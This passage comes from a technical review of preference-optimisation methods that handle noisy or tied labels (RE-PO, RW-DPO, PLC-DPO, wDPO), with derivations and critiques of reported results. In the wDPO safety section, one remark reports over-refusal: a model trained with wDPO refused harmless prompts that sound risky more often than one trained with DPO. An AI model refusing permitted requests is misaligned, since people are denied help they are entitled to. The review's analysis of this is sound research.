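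For each batch, RE-PO computes the posteriors, updates the language model, and then updates the reliability η of each annotator in the batch. With α = 0.1 and a batch of A, B and C, the average posterior is 0.81, and η falls from 0.90 to 0.89.

When α = 0.1, the last seven updates carry about half of the weight. They provide enough labels when one source supplied the whole batch. With hundreds of annotators, a batch may contain only one or two labels from any of them, so each annotator's estimated reliability depends largely on a handful of recent labels.

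The starting value of η also matters, because every margin is zero at the first step of DPO, so every posterior equals η and averaging them leaves η unchanged. The published algorithm accepts any starting value from 0.5 to 1, but neither endpoint works. At 0.5, every gradient is zero, so the model never moves and η never changes. At 1, every posterior is 1, so the method is plain DPO throughout.

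Starting the reliabilities above one half also resolves an ambiguity in the likelihood. Luo and colleagues point out, for their own version, that reversing all the model's preferences and replacing each reliability r with 1 − r leaves the likelihood unchanged. A good model with reliable annotators therefore fits the data exactly as well as a reversed model with annotators who are usually wrong.

Crowd-BT's simulations show how much the results can depend on the starting reliabilities. Chen and colleagues started every reliability at 1. When the simulated annotators were right two thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 86.9% of object pairs correctly, compared with 80.0% for Bradley-Terry. When they were right only one third of the time, the figures were 10.9% and 17.1%. Crowd-BT's result rose to 89.7% when it started from each annotator's score on five comparisons with known answers.

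### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, repeating the reliability update from any starting value between 0 and 1 leads to the source's true reliability. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the language model is already perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true preference probabilities, and that these are not all exactly 0.5. It also replaces the batch average with an average over the whole population of a source's labels.

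The proof first shows that the true reliability is a fixed point of the update. If η is already correct, each w is the true probability that a label is correct, and the average of these probabilities is the share of correct labels, which is η. The proof then shows that this fixed point is the only one. With the model held fixed, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in η, so it has a single peak, and the fixed points of the update are exactly the values of η where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero.

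In the example of the 90% preference with 20% flips, the reliability starts at 0.95, falls to 0.91, 0.87 and 0.84 in the first three updates, and continues towards 0.80.

Calibration is a demanding assumption, since a model that already had the true preference probabilities would need no preference training. If the model gave the preferred response 60% instead of 90%, the same labels would drive the estimated reliability to 1. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could be confident in wrong labels, and they rely on experiments to show that ordinary instruction-tuned models are good enough. A later section discusses the separate problem of whether reliability is identifiable from the data while the model is still learning.

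Other methods use more evidence about the source of the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses conflicting judgements from several annotators on the same comparison, and alternates between inferring the true preference and updating its estimates of the annotators' reliability. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies EM to the users of a chat service, who seldom label the same pair twice. It generates the two responses with different language models and uses the asymmetry between the models in place of repeated labels.

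### Extending the method to other losses

RE-PO needs a probability for each direction, and not every preference loss comes with one. Cao and colleagues construct it from the loss itself. They make the probability of each direction proportional to e^(−loss), which gives

P(recorded direction is true) = σ( L(opposite direction) − L(recorded direction) )

This gives σ(m) for DPO, as expected, and less familiar expressions for three other losses in the paper. Let h be the implicit margin without its factor β, and let d be the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the model being trained.

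| Loss | Log-odds of the recorded direction |
|---|---|
| DPO | βh |
| IPO | 2h/β |
| CPO | (1 + β)d |
| SimPO, with margin s and target γ | log[ (1 + e^(s + γ)) / (1 + e^(γ − s)) ] |

In the paper's notation, IPO minimises the squared distance between h and a target of 1/(2β). When we subtract the losses for the two preference directions, the squares cancel and only 2h/β remains, which RE-PO converts into a probability. The weighted loss it builds from this probability is a logistic loss that no longer contains IPO's target. It is the same as RE-PO's version of DPO with β replaced by 2/β. With β = 0.1, the probability also rises very steeply with h, so a difference of only 0.1 in h gives a probability of 88%.

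Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is similarly affected. It adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen response independently of the rejected one, but in the constructed probability that term remains only as part of the difference between the two responses. Since CPO has no reference policy, long responses usually start with lower scores, and RE-PO may assign a posterior close to zero to a label that favours a long response before training begins.

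SimPO's target margin also loses some of its effect. On a pair with s = 2, SimPO with γ = 0.5 has a push of 0.18, and a loss without a target has a push of 0.12. The constructed loss has a push of only 0.09, even when w is 1.

Cao and colleagues say the constructed objective can differ from the original for losses that are not likelihoods. If their code follows the printed equations, adding RE-PO to IPO, CPO or SimPO changes the basic loss as well as introducing a reliability, so only the comparison with DPO isolates the effect of the posterior.

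### RE-PO's own experiments

The main experiments train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on two datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts, with responses sampled from the models themselves. The datasets do not record which annotator labelled each pair, so Cao and colleagues treat all the labels as coming from a single virtual annotator. The whole dataset therefore has one η, and two pairs with the same margin get the same posterior. These experiments test a single noise rate with an exact likelihood, but they do not test whether the method can tell good annotators from bad ones.

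The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, first length-controlled (LC) and then raw.

| Model and loss | LC: standard | LC: smoothing | LC: RE-PO | Raw: standard | Raw: smoothing | Raw: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 27.1 | 32.9 |
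| Mistral, CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 41.6 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama, SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 43.8 |

RE-PO scores higher than the standard loss in all sixteen comparisons. The largest length-controlled gain is for DPO on Mistral, from 28.5 to 35.5. (The paper's text gives the standard IPO score on Llama as 48.6, but its table gives 43.6, which matches the stated gain.) Several gains are about two points, roughly one standard error of the difference if the errors are similar to those Sun and colleagues reported for this benchmark. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any one of the smaller gains.

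RE-PO beats plain smoothing in thirteen of sixteen comparisons, including all four with DPO, where smoothing is the conservative loss described earlier. Smoothing does better on both scores with CPO on Mistral, and on the length-controlled rate with SimPO on Llama (48.1 against 46.9). Training with RE-PO took only about 11% longer on average, but 32 to 40% longer with SimPO.

### How much the settings matter

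RE-PO adds two settings to the base loss, the starting reliability and the update rate α. Cao and colleagues varied each one for DPO on Mistral while keeping the other at its main value. Standard DPO scored 28.5 and 28.6 on the first two measures.

| Starting η | α | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
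| 0.75 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 30.1 | 27.2 | 13.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 12.8 |

The headline score of 35.5 comes from a starting reliability of 0.9, and it falls to about 31 when the starting value is 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to trusting noisy labels too much at 0.99 and good labels too little at 0.75 and 0.55. If so, the score should decline gradually as the starting value moves away from 0.9, but it is almost the same at 0.75 and 0.55. According to the theorem, the starting value should not affect the final reliability. It can still affect the language model, which trains on the early posteriors before η has settled.

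The peak could also be due to chance. The main experiments use whichever of these eight settings scored best on the same benchmark, so 35.5 probably overstates what a developer would get from a new run. The other seven settings average 31.3, still 2.8 points above DPO. All seven beat DPO on the length-controlled score, but two fall below it on the raw score.

Both have a small α. At 0.001, the starting value still carries 90% of the weight after 100 batches, so η changes very little for much of the run. But the poor raw scores suggest that updating the reliability matters. When Cho and colleagues reran RE-PO on other models, it did not always beat DPO (discussed in a later section).

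### Tests with more than one annotator

MultiPref records which annotator gave each label, so RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 people in the training set. Cao and colleagues trained both models on MultiPref and repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

| Model | Judge | DPO, length-controlled / raw | RE-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
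| Mistral-7B | Main evaluation | 28.8 / 26.4 | 31.8 / 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek | 30.2 / 27.1 | 32.9 / 30.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Main evaluation | 36.7 / 39.3 | 41.1 / 44.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek | 36.3 / 38.5 | 40.4 / 42.7 |

The gains are similar under both judges. They are also similar to those with a single virtual annotator, so the annotators' identities may not have added much. A run on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all annotators would directly measure how much the identities add.

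Most of the learned reliabilities are close to 1, but some are much lower. These low values remain for any starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, although a higher start moves the main group closer to 1. RE-PO's estimates therefore reflect some real difference between annotators. That difference may not be accuracy, because many disagreements in MultiPref reflect taste, and an annotator with unusual taste also contradicts the model often.

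Cao and colleagues checked the estimates against known reliability in a controlled test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and flipped increasing shares of them in a copy of the dataset. The estimated reliability closely matched the true reliability. In a second test with two annotators, the estimate stayed steady for the annotator whose labels were unaltered and fell for the other as the noise increased.

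This is the most direct evidence that the reliability update works, but the test is easier than ordinary use because the added errors were random. In the second test, each annotator also had a full copy of the dataset, so any disagreement between the two meant that one was wrong. Dawid and Skene's method depends on this kind of repeated labelling, which most preference datasets lack. Using a small model sped up convergence, but it does not ensure the calibration that the theorem requires.

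### A separate reliability for every pair

Reversing a label requires a reliability below one half. RE-PO can estimate a reliability that low for an annotator who is usually wrong, and it then reverses the effect of all that annotator's labels. It cannot single out one misclick by a careful annotator, because an annotator's reliability applies to all of their labels.

Luo and colleagues solve this in principle by giving each pair its own η. Their method, RW-DPO, uses the same marginal likelihood, but one label is not enough to estimate a pair's η. Without further restrictions, the likelihood is highest when η = 1 for every pair where the model's ranking matches the label and η = 0 for every other pair. The method would then reverse every label that differs from the model's ranking, even if the label was correct.

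RW-DPO prevents this by adding a penalty that grows as η falls below 1. A pair keeps η = 1 unless the model's margin favours the rejected response by more than a small amount. Beyond that point, η falls gradually as the margin against the label grows. The penalty levels off below a certain value of η, so a large enough margin against the label can take η to 0, and the pair then trains the model in the opposite direction with the full strength of DPO. Because margins grow during training, Luo and colleagues divide them by a robust measure of their spread before computing η. They also start from a model already trained with DPO, so that its margins carry some information.

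In simulations with a simple linear preference model, where flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO lowered η for 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the correct ones. A language model's margins were much less informative about which labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 10 to 30% of the labels flipped at random. RW-DPO lowered η for 30 to 31% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones, so at most half of the labels with lowered η were wrong. With the settings they chose here, η stayed above one half even for those labels, so RW-DPO gave them less weight, as RE-PO would have done, but reversed none of them.

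## Telling a flipped pair from a tie

RE-PO and RW-DPO both assume that one response in every pair is better, which is not true of a tie. Two methods from 2026, PLC-DPO and wDPO, are meant to treat ties differently from flipped labels. Both use only the margins of the model being trained, so they have to identify ties and flipped labels from the same number.

### Why two states are too few

If people choose each of two responses half the time, the best DPO margin for the pair is log(0.5/0.5), or zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that on a tied pair, the model should therefore keep the reference policy's ratio between the two responses' probabilities.

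In principle, a two-state posterior could bring a tied pair's margin to zero, because at w = 0.5 RE-PO's push of w − σ(m) moves the margin toward zero from either side. But the posterior Cao and colleagues compute is seldom 0.5 on a tie. With η = 0.9, it starts at 0.9 and reaches 0.5 only at a margin of −2.2, where the model already favors the rejected response. Even a posterior of 0.5 could mean either that one response is better and the method can't determine which, or that neither is better.

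Statisticians had an answer by 1970 for data in which judges can declare a tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability, and Chen and colleagues put both versions into DPO. At the setting they use, Davidson's model is equivalent to asking two judges, each working with half the margin, and calling the pair a tie when they disagree:

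P(first response wins) = σ(m/2)², P(tie) = 2 σ(m/2) σ(−m/2)

An evenly matched pair then ties half the time. The push on a recorded tie is 0.5 − σ(m/2), which is −0.23 for A, 0 for B and +0.23 for C.

To test these losses on translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them against a human reference. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO lowered translation quality, even though the higher-scoring translation always counted as chosen. The tied pairs also kept the model closer to the reference policy, as expected if the ideal margin for a tie is zero. With the tie-aware losses, adding the same pairs did not lower quality.

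Those losses need data that mark which pairs are ties, and most preference datasets don't. Without those marks, a flipped pair is hardest to tell from a tie when the two responses are close in quality, though missing a flip there also does less harm. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, only comparisons with a true reward gap above some threshold could be flipped. As the threshold rose from 1.5 to 4.5, the share of flipped labels that RW-DPO detected rose from 70% to 98%.

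### How PLC-DPO sorts the pairs

Cho and colleagues give every pair three weights, one for each possible state of its label: clean, flipped or tied. They start by measuring the pair's margin against the margins of other recent pairs:

z = (m − μ) / s

Here μ is a running average of the margins and s is their running spread (the standard deviation, with a floor to keep it from getting too small). By default each batch replaces 2% of the old values, so about half of the average comes from the last 34 batches. The method then scores the three states:

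- clean: log π_clean + z / 0.55
- flipped: log π_flip − z / 0.55
- tied: log π_tie − |z| / 1.15

The π values are fixed starting preferences, and 0.55 and 1.15 are the default temperatures, which control how quickly the evidence changes the scores. A softmax turns the scores into weights q that sum to one. A high z favours the clean state, a low z favours the flipped state, and a z near zero means the tied state can get more weight. Cho and colleagues call these routing weights and caution that they are not calibrated probabilities. A flip weight of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of such labels are wrong, because the scores don't come from a model of how labels and margins arise.

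Each state has its own loss:

- clean: −log σ(m)
- flipped: −log σ(−m)
- tied: log(1 + e^|m|)

In PLC-DPO, the clean loss is ordinary DPO, and the flipped loss is DPO with the label reversed. The tied loss equals the flipped loss when the margin is positive and the clean loss when it is negative, so it is lowest at a margin of zero. Its gradient pushes the margin towards zero with a magnitude of at least 0.5 until the margin reaches zero, whereas the gradient of Davidson's tie loss fades as the margin shrinks. At a margin of 0.1, the two magnitudes are 0.52 and 0.01. While the margin is positive, the way PLC-DPO divides weight between the tied and flipped states does not affect the combined gradient.

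PLC-DPO holds the weights fixed when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by shifting a pair's weight toward a state with lower loss instead of learning from the pair.

Early in training the margins carry little information, so the default recipe uses plain DPO for the first 7% of the run. A correction strength γ then rises towards a maximum of 0.85. A confidence gate scales γ for each pair according to its largest weight:

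C = [ (q_max − 1/3) / (2/3) ]^0.8

C is 0 if the three weights are equal and 1 if one state has all the weight. The final loss gives weight 1 − γC to the plain DPO loss and γC to the weighted sum of the three losses. If the method can't classify a pair, C is 0 and the loss is plain DPO, which treats the recorded label as correct.

### When PLC-DPO reverses a label

Suppose that a pair's flip weight is 1. The final loss is then (1 − γ)L(m) + γL(−m), which is label smoothing with ε = γ, and so

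push = 1 − γ − σ(m)

Conservative DPO applies a small ε to every pair, while PLC-DPO can apply an ε of up to 0.85 to the pairs it flags as suspect. At 0.85, the push is negative for any margin above −1.73, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. RE-PO can't reverse labels this way when a source is right more often than wrong, because its posterior for such a source is always higher than σ(m). PLC-DPO computes its weights from z, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

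Pair C, at m = −2, falls just outside the range. Its push is +0.03 even with all the weight on the flipped state. PLC-DPO barely trains on the labels that the model contradicts most strongly, and reverses suspect labels whose margins are closer to zero or positive.

Most of the correction also comes late in training. Cho and colleagues report that γC averaged 0.286 over a full run but only 0.026 in the first fifth.

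### A below-average margin counts as suspicious

Because z measures a pair's margin against the running average, PLC-DPO can treat a label as suspect even when the model gives it a probability above 50%. For example, if a pair has m = +0.5, the average margin is 1 and the spread is 0.5, then the model gives the label a probability of 62%, but z is −1.

The paper does not give the starting preferences, so this example assumes 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flipped and tied. This pair's weights are then 0.16 for clean, 0.78 for flipped and 0.05 for tied. At full strength its push is −0.14, compared with +0.38 under DPO and +0.31 under RE-PO with η = 0.9.

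The next table applies the same assumptions to the three example pairs. One column assumes that A, B and C appear equally often in training. The other uses the average and spread from the earlier group of 90 pairs like A and 10 like C.

| Pair | Margin m | Push, DPO | Push, RE-PO | Push, PLC-DPO: average 0, spread 1.63 | Push, PLC-DPO: average 1.6, spread 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
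| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| C | −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Pair B has the ideal margin for a tie, but when the average margin is 1.6, its flip weight is 0.92 and its tie weight is only 0.03, so PLC-DPO trains the model to prefer the rejected response. The tie score is highest for a pair with an average margin, while the tied loss pulls the margin towards zero. The score and the loss are consistent only while the average is close to zero. As training raises the average, real ties fall below it and PLC-DPO starts to treat them as flips.

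The same comparison with the average is risky on clean data, because some margins are below average however accurate the labels are. If the margins were normally distributed, the assumed starting preferences would give 28% of pairs more flip weight than clean weight, even with no wrong labels. These preferences are probably not far from the real ones, because they would produce average weights of 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05, and Cho and colleagues measured 0.68, 0.27 and 0.06 in a test with 5% of labels flipped.

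The damage from such false alarms seems limited. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, two datasets that Cho and colleagues regard as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO's win rates against DPO trained on the same data were 50.0% and 50.9%, which is no loss but no real gain either. Perhaps many low-margin pairs are close in quality, so reversing them does the model little harm.

### Does the flip weight find flipped labels?

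Cho and colleagues measure detection with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen, deliberately flipped pair has a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unaltered pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on data in which they had flipped the labels of "hard" pairs.

| Labels flipped | Mean flip weight, all pairs | Mean, flipped pairs | Mean, unaltered pairs | AUROC |
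|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.336 | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.417 | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.470 | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

The average flip weight rises with the amount of corruption, which Cho and colleagues describe as a clear dose response. But much of the increase goes to unaltered pairs. At 5% corruption, PLC-DPO assigns much lower flip weights to the flipped pairs than to the others, and 99% of the total flip weight goes to unaltered pairs. The AUROC is above chance only at 30% corruption, and even then unaltered pairs carry about two thirds of the flip weight.

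Cho and colleagues caution that the unaltered pairs may include natural errors, ambiguous pairs and effects of length or style. Natural errors could lower the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't explain a value of 0.293, which means that flipped pairs usually have higher margins than unaltered pairs.

The way the researchers chose the hard pairs might explain this, but the paper does not define them. If a pair was hard because the model contradicted its original label, then flipping the label would make it agree with the model, and a low flip weight would be correct. Flipping more labels would bring in less extreme pairs and raise the AUROC, as happens in the table. If so, the low values would partly reflect errors in the original labels, and the test would measure detection poorly.

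Another test, also with 20% of the labels flipped, gave an AUROC of 0.731 instead of 0.493. The mean flip weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unmodified ones. Cho and colleagues don't call these pairs hard, and their appendix describes flipping each label at random with a fixed probability. The choice of pairs is therefore the most likely reason for the difference, but they don't compare the two results. Even in this test, the unmodified pairs accounted for 62% of the total flip weight, because there were four times as many of them.

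Some of those pairs may have had wrong labels. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with their original labels, a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 22.9% of pairs, and the flip weight predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.779. However, the same reward model also scores the trained models in most of the paper's experiments. When PLC-DPO reverses a label and the new label matches this reward model's ranking, the trained model's score is likely to rise even if the original label was correct.

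### Does the tie weight find ties?

To test ties directly, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses and chose each winner at random. The table gives the average win rate on three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same data.

| Tied pairs added | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
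| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's advantage grows by ten points as the ties increase, although it doesn't grow at every step as the paper claims. RE-PO, which has no tied state, gains about five points. The results don't show that the tied state is responsible, because PLC-DPO's flipped state can also stop the model from learning an arbitrary label.

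The routing weights suggest that it often does. Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs to the dataset with 30% ties, without further training.

| Mean weight | Added ties | Other pairs | AUROC for finding the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 0.194 | 0.127 | 0.659 |
| Tied | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.619 |
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 | 0.659 |

On average, ties had only 0.010 more tie weight than other pairs, but 0.067 more flip weight. This matches the calculation for pair B, where a true tie looked like a flip. Mistaking a tie for a flip does no harm while the margin is positive, because the two losses are the same there. Once the margin is negative, the flipped loss keeps pushing towards the rejected response, whereas the tied loss would push back towards the chosen one.

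On MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, the model's tie weights also rose only slightly with human disagreement. The mean tie weight was 0.081 on pairs where the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where some dissented and 0.100 where a tie was the most common vote. These differences are statistically significant because there are more than 10,000 pairs, but even in the last group the model put 90% of the weight, on average, on the two directions combined.

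### What each part of PLC-DPO contributes

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback, without adding wrong labels. The scores are average win rates against DPO on four benchmarks.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tied state | 57.6% |
| Without standardising the margin | 57.5% |
| Reducing the weight of uncertain pairs only | 53.4% |
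| Without the flipped state | 51.6% |
| Without warm-up or the gate | 48.9% |

Most of the gain depends on the flipped state. Just reducing the weight of uncertain pairs recovers about a third of the gain, which supports reversing labels instead of discarding them.

The tied state adds only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. One of the four benchmarks, Vicuna, has 80 prompts, and in a separate test with three random seeds, PLC-DPO's Vicuna score had a standard deviation of seven points. The researchers also chose benchmarks on which the full method showed the clearest trend. This excluded MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, where PLC-DPO lost to DPO with this model.

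PLC-DPO did slightly worse than DPO when the warm-up and the gate were both removed, but this ablation can't separate their effects. A separate test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the gate matters more. With the gate but no warm-up, the average win rate was 57.9%, almost the same as the default's 58.3%. A longer warm-up of 15% of training gave 64.4%, and 30% gave 59.1%, so these scores may vary by several points by chance.

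### wDPO's separate interventions

*wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate steps. It partly reverses labels that the model strongly contradicts, and it limits the influence of high-loss pairs, which it associates with nearly indistinguishable responses. The results below come from a version of the paper that calls the method CompassDPO.

Label correction begins after 30% of training. For each pair, wDPO calculates how much reversing the label would lower the loss. This gain, L(m) − L(−m), simplifies to −m, so the method is looking for the most negative margins in the batch. It uses sparsemax, a function that divides a total among the highest scores and gives the others nothing, to assign correction weights v between 0 and 1. The corrected loss is

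(1 − v) L(m) + v L(−m), so push = σ(−m) − v

This is again label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. For pair C, a weight of 0.5 lowers the push from 0.88 to 0.38, and a weight of 1 makes it −0.12. Unlike PLC-DPO, wDPO can therefore reverse the push on C.

A budget limits the average weight in a batch to 0.3. The correction is meant to be sparse, but this budget would allow the method to reverse nearly a third of the labels outright. Under the printed formula, if every margin in the batch is positive, all the scores are zero and sparsemax divides the total equally, so every pair gets a weight of 0.3 even though none looks suspicious. The code may handle this case separately.

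The other step is a form of winsorization, a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in towards a limit. wDPO takes the 70th percentile of the losses in the batch as its threshold τ and replaces each higher loss ℓ with

(1 − λ) ℓ + λ τ

If τ is treated as a constant, capping multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − λ. The capping strength λ increases as the loss rises further above τ, and overall capping increases when more margins in the batch are negative.

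Liu and colleagues call the cap soft, but at their settings it can remove a pair's influence entirely. When margins are balanced around zero, λ reaches 1 for any pair whose excess loss is more than about 1.15 times the average excess above the threshold.

This step doesn't single out ties either. A tie with a margin near zero has a loss of about 0.69, and C has a loss of 2.13, so capping weakens C more than B. Both steps respond mainly to how strongly the model contradicts the label. A hard pair with a correct label can therefore trigger either one, and a tie may trigger neither.

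Liu and colleagues tested wDPO mainly on safety training, using PKU-SafeRLHF and Pythia-2.8B. The win rate in the table is the share of responses that GPT-4.1 mini judged safer than the dataset's chosen response. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that MD-Judge, a model trained to detect harmful answers, labelled unsafe.

| Labels flipped | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: Dr.DPO | Win rate: wDPO | Unsafe: DPO | Unsafe: Dr.DPO | Unsafe: wDPO |
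|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 66.3% | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 52.9% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

wDPO does better than DPO by a wide margin, but Dr.DPO achieves most of the same improvement without reversing any labels. wDPO's lead over Dr.DPO in win rate is about two points at every noise rate. Its lead in the unsafe rate does grow, from four points to ten, as it should if the method protects against flips. On four other safety benchmarks, the average unsafe rate was 7.7% for wDPO, 11.4% for Dr.DPO and 41.2% for DPO. With Llama-3.2-3B the corresponding rates were 1.0%, 1.2% and 8.6%.

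A model can also lower its unsafe rate by refusing too much. On harmless prompts that sound risky, Llama refused more often when trained with wDPO than with DPO, but less often than with Dr.DPO.

In ablations, capping high losses helped wDPO more than correcting labels did, whereas PLC-DPO lost most of its gain without the flipped state. The ablations used different data, models and judges, any of which may explain the difference, so it is still unclear whether reversing a suspect label is generally better than reducing its weight.

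Both methods depend on waiting until the margins are informative or on holding back uncertain corrections. When wDPO corrected labels from the first step, it could do worse than plain DPO. It also did worse when the correction budget rose much above 0.4, which Liu and colleagues attribute to wDPO changing labels on pairs that were only difficult or nearly tied.

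## What the estimated reliability measures: error, closeness or dissent

Suppose 74% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour the first response. The other 26% may be mistakes, the responses in each pair may be so close in quality that careful annotators often choose differently, or about a quarter of people may want a different kind of answer. A mistake should have no influence on the model, a close pair should produce a small margin, and a minority preference should count in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The methods in the previous sections reduce all three to one number per pair or per annotator. There are three main reasons to doubt that this number measures error.

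### The same labels fit several reliabilities

Let q be the share of labels that favour the first response, p the true rate of preference for it, and η the reliability of the labels. As in the likelihood that RE-PO uses,

q = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), which rearranges to 2q − 1 = (2η − 1)(2p − 1)

The labels determine only the product on the right. For q = 0.74 the product is 0.48, and any values of η and p with that product fit equally well. For example, the labeller could have a reliability of 1 with a true preference of 0.74, a reliability of 0.9 with a preference of 0.8, or a reliability of 0.8 with a preference of 0.9. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, but their correct margins are 1.05, 1.39 and 2.20, so the model should learn a different strength of preference in each.

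Collecting several labels for each pair may help, depending on who gives them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that the average of m labels from randomly chosen annotators is an unbiased estimate of the population's rate, with a variance that falls as 1/m. Averaging measures q more precisely but does not split it into η and p. The useful evidence for that split is how often two labels on the same pair agree. The table assumes that annotators make errors independently.

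| Reliability η | True preference p | Two people agree, one true answer per pair | Two people agree, tastes differ | One person agrees with their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 82% | 62% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 68% | 62% | 68% |

In the third column, every pair has one true answer, and p is the share of pairs for which that answer is the first response. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability η² + (1 − η)². In the fourth column, each person has a fixed taste, and p is the share of people who prefer the first response. Two randomly chosen people then agree equally often under all three explanations, and only a second label from the same person can distinguish the explanations.

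Annotator error is also hard to distinguish from closeness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates realistic annotators by making errors more likely when two responses have similar scores. The probability of a correct label is σ(k × gap), where the gap is the difference in scores and k measures the annotator's accuracy. With k = 1, a gap of 1.05 gives 74% correct labels. This matches the form of the Bradley-Terry model, so annotators who misjudge close responses produce the same labels as people with a weak real preference. For example, doubling every gap and halving k leaves the label probabilities unchanged.

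A developer can rule out some of these explanations by assuming that reliability, η, is the same for every pair. The share of labels favouring a response then cannot exceed η. If 97% of the labels agree on some clear pairs, η must be at least 0.97, and most of the disagreement on other pairs must be real. This reasoning fails if annotators are accurate on clear pairs but careless on close ones.

Each family of methods needs some assumption or extra data of this kind.

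| Methods | What separates reliability from preference |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing, debiased loss | One flip rate for all pairs, which the developer supplies |
| γ-PO, Dr.DPO, ROPO, wDPO | The model's own ordering, which must be right more often than the labels it contradicts |
| PLC-DPO | The model's margins and preset shares of clean, flipped and tied pairs |
| RE-PO | Calibrated model probabilities and one reliability for each source, with annotator identities where the data record them |
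| RW-DPO | The assumption that most labels are correct |
| MADPO, Semi-DPO | Scores from other models, which must not share the labels' errors |
| Dawid and Skene's method, Crowd-BT | Repeated labels from known annotators |

The assumption of random flips is stronger than it may seem. *ROPO* argues that different flip rates in the two directions are equivalent to a single rate, because swapping the positions of the responses reverses the label. This holds for a bias towards the response shown first, but not for a bias towards long answers, because a long answer is long in either position.

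Even under the right assumptions, a single label gives little evidence about its own pair. Luo and colleagues consider a test that uses the true margin and starts with even odds that the label is flipped. The best such test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|margin|), which is 50% at a margin of zero, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset requires margins of about the logarithm of the dataset's size. For the 19,852 pairs in their language-model experiment, that is a margin of 9.9, which means a near-certain preference on every pair.

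Stronger assumptions can sometimes replace information about annotators. In a toy example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' separate preferences without knowing who gave which label. But the example uses a correct description of how both annotators behave, which a developer with real data would not have.

### When the model checks its own labels

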